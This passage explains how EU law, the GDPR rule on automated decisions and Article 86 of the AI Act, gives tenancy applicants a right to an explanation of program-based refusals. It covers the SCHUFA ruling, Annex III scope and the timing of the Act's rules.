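In this ruling the Court accepts, as Zerilli and colleagues do, that people do not need a program's full inner workings, but it does not let a company offer an explanation that is merely plausible. If the letting program went by postcode, a letter that cited income would fail the Court's test, however well income predicted the refusals. The second branch would not necessarily avoid the rule by having a clerk send the letter, because in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily.

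Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a program's output. It applies to most of the "high-risk" uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness but does not mention private letting, so the applicant might have to argue that a tenant score is a kind of credit score.

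Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the uses in Annex III until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date for Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. If that happened, people could have a right to an explanation before it clearly applied to any system.

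Neither the GDPR rule on automated decisions nor Article 86 applies to an officer who reads the form without using a program. If both branches were in the EU, the applicant could bring a discrimination claim against either, but the GDPR rule would require only the second to explain what it had actually done with her postcode.
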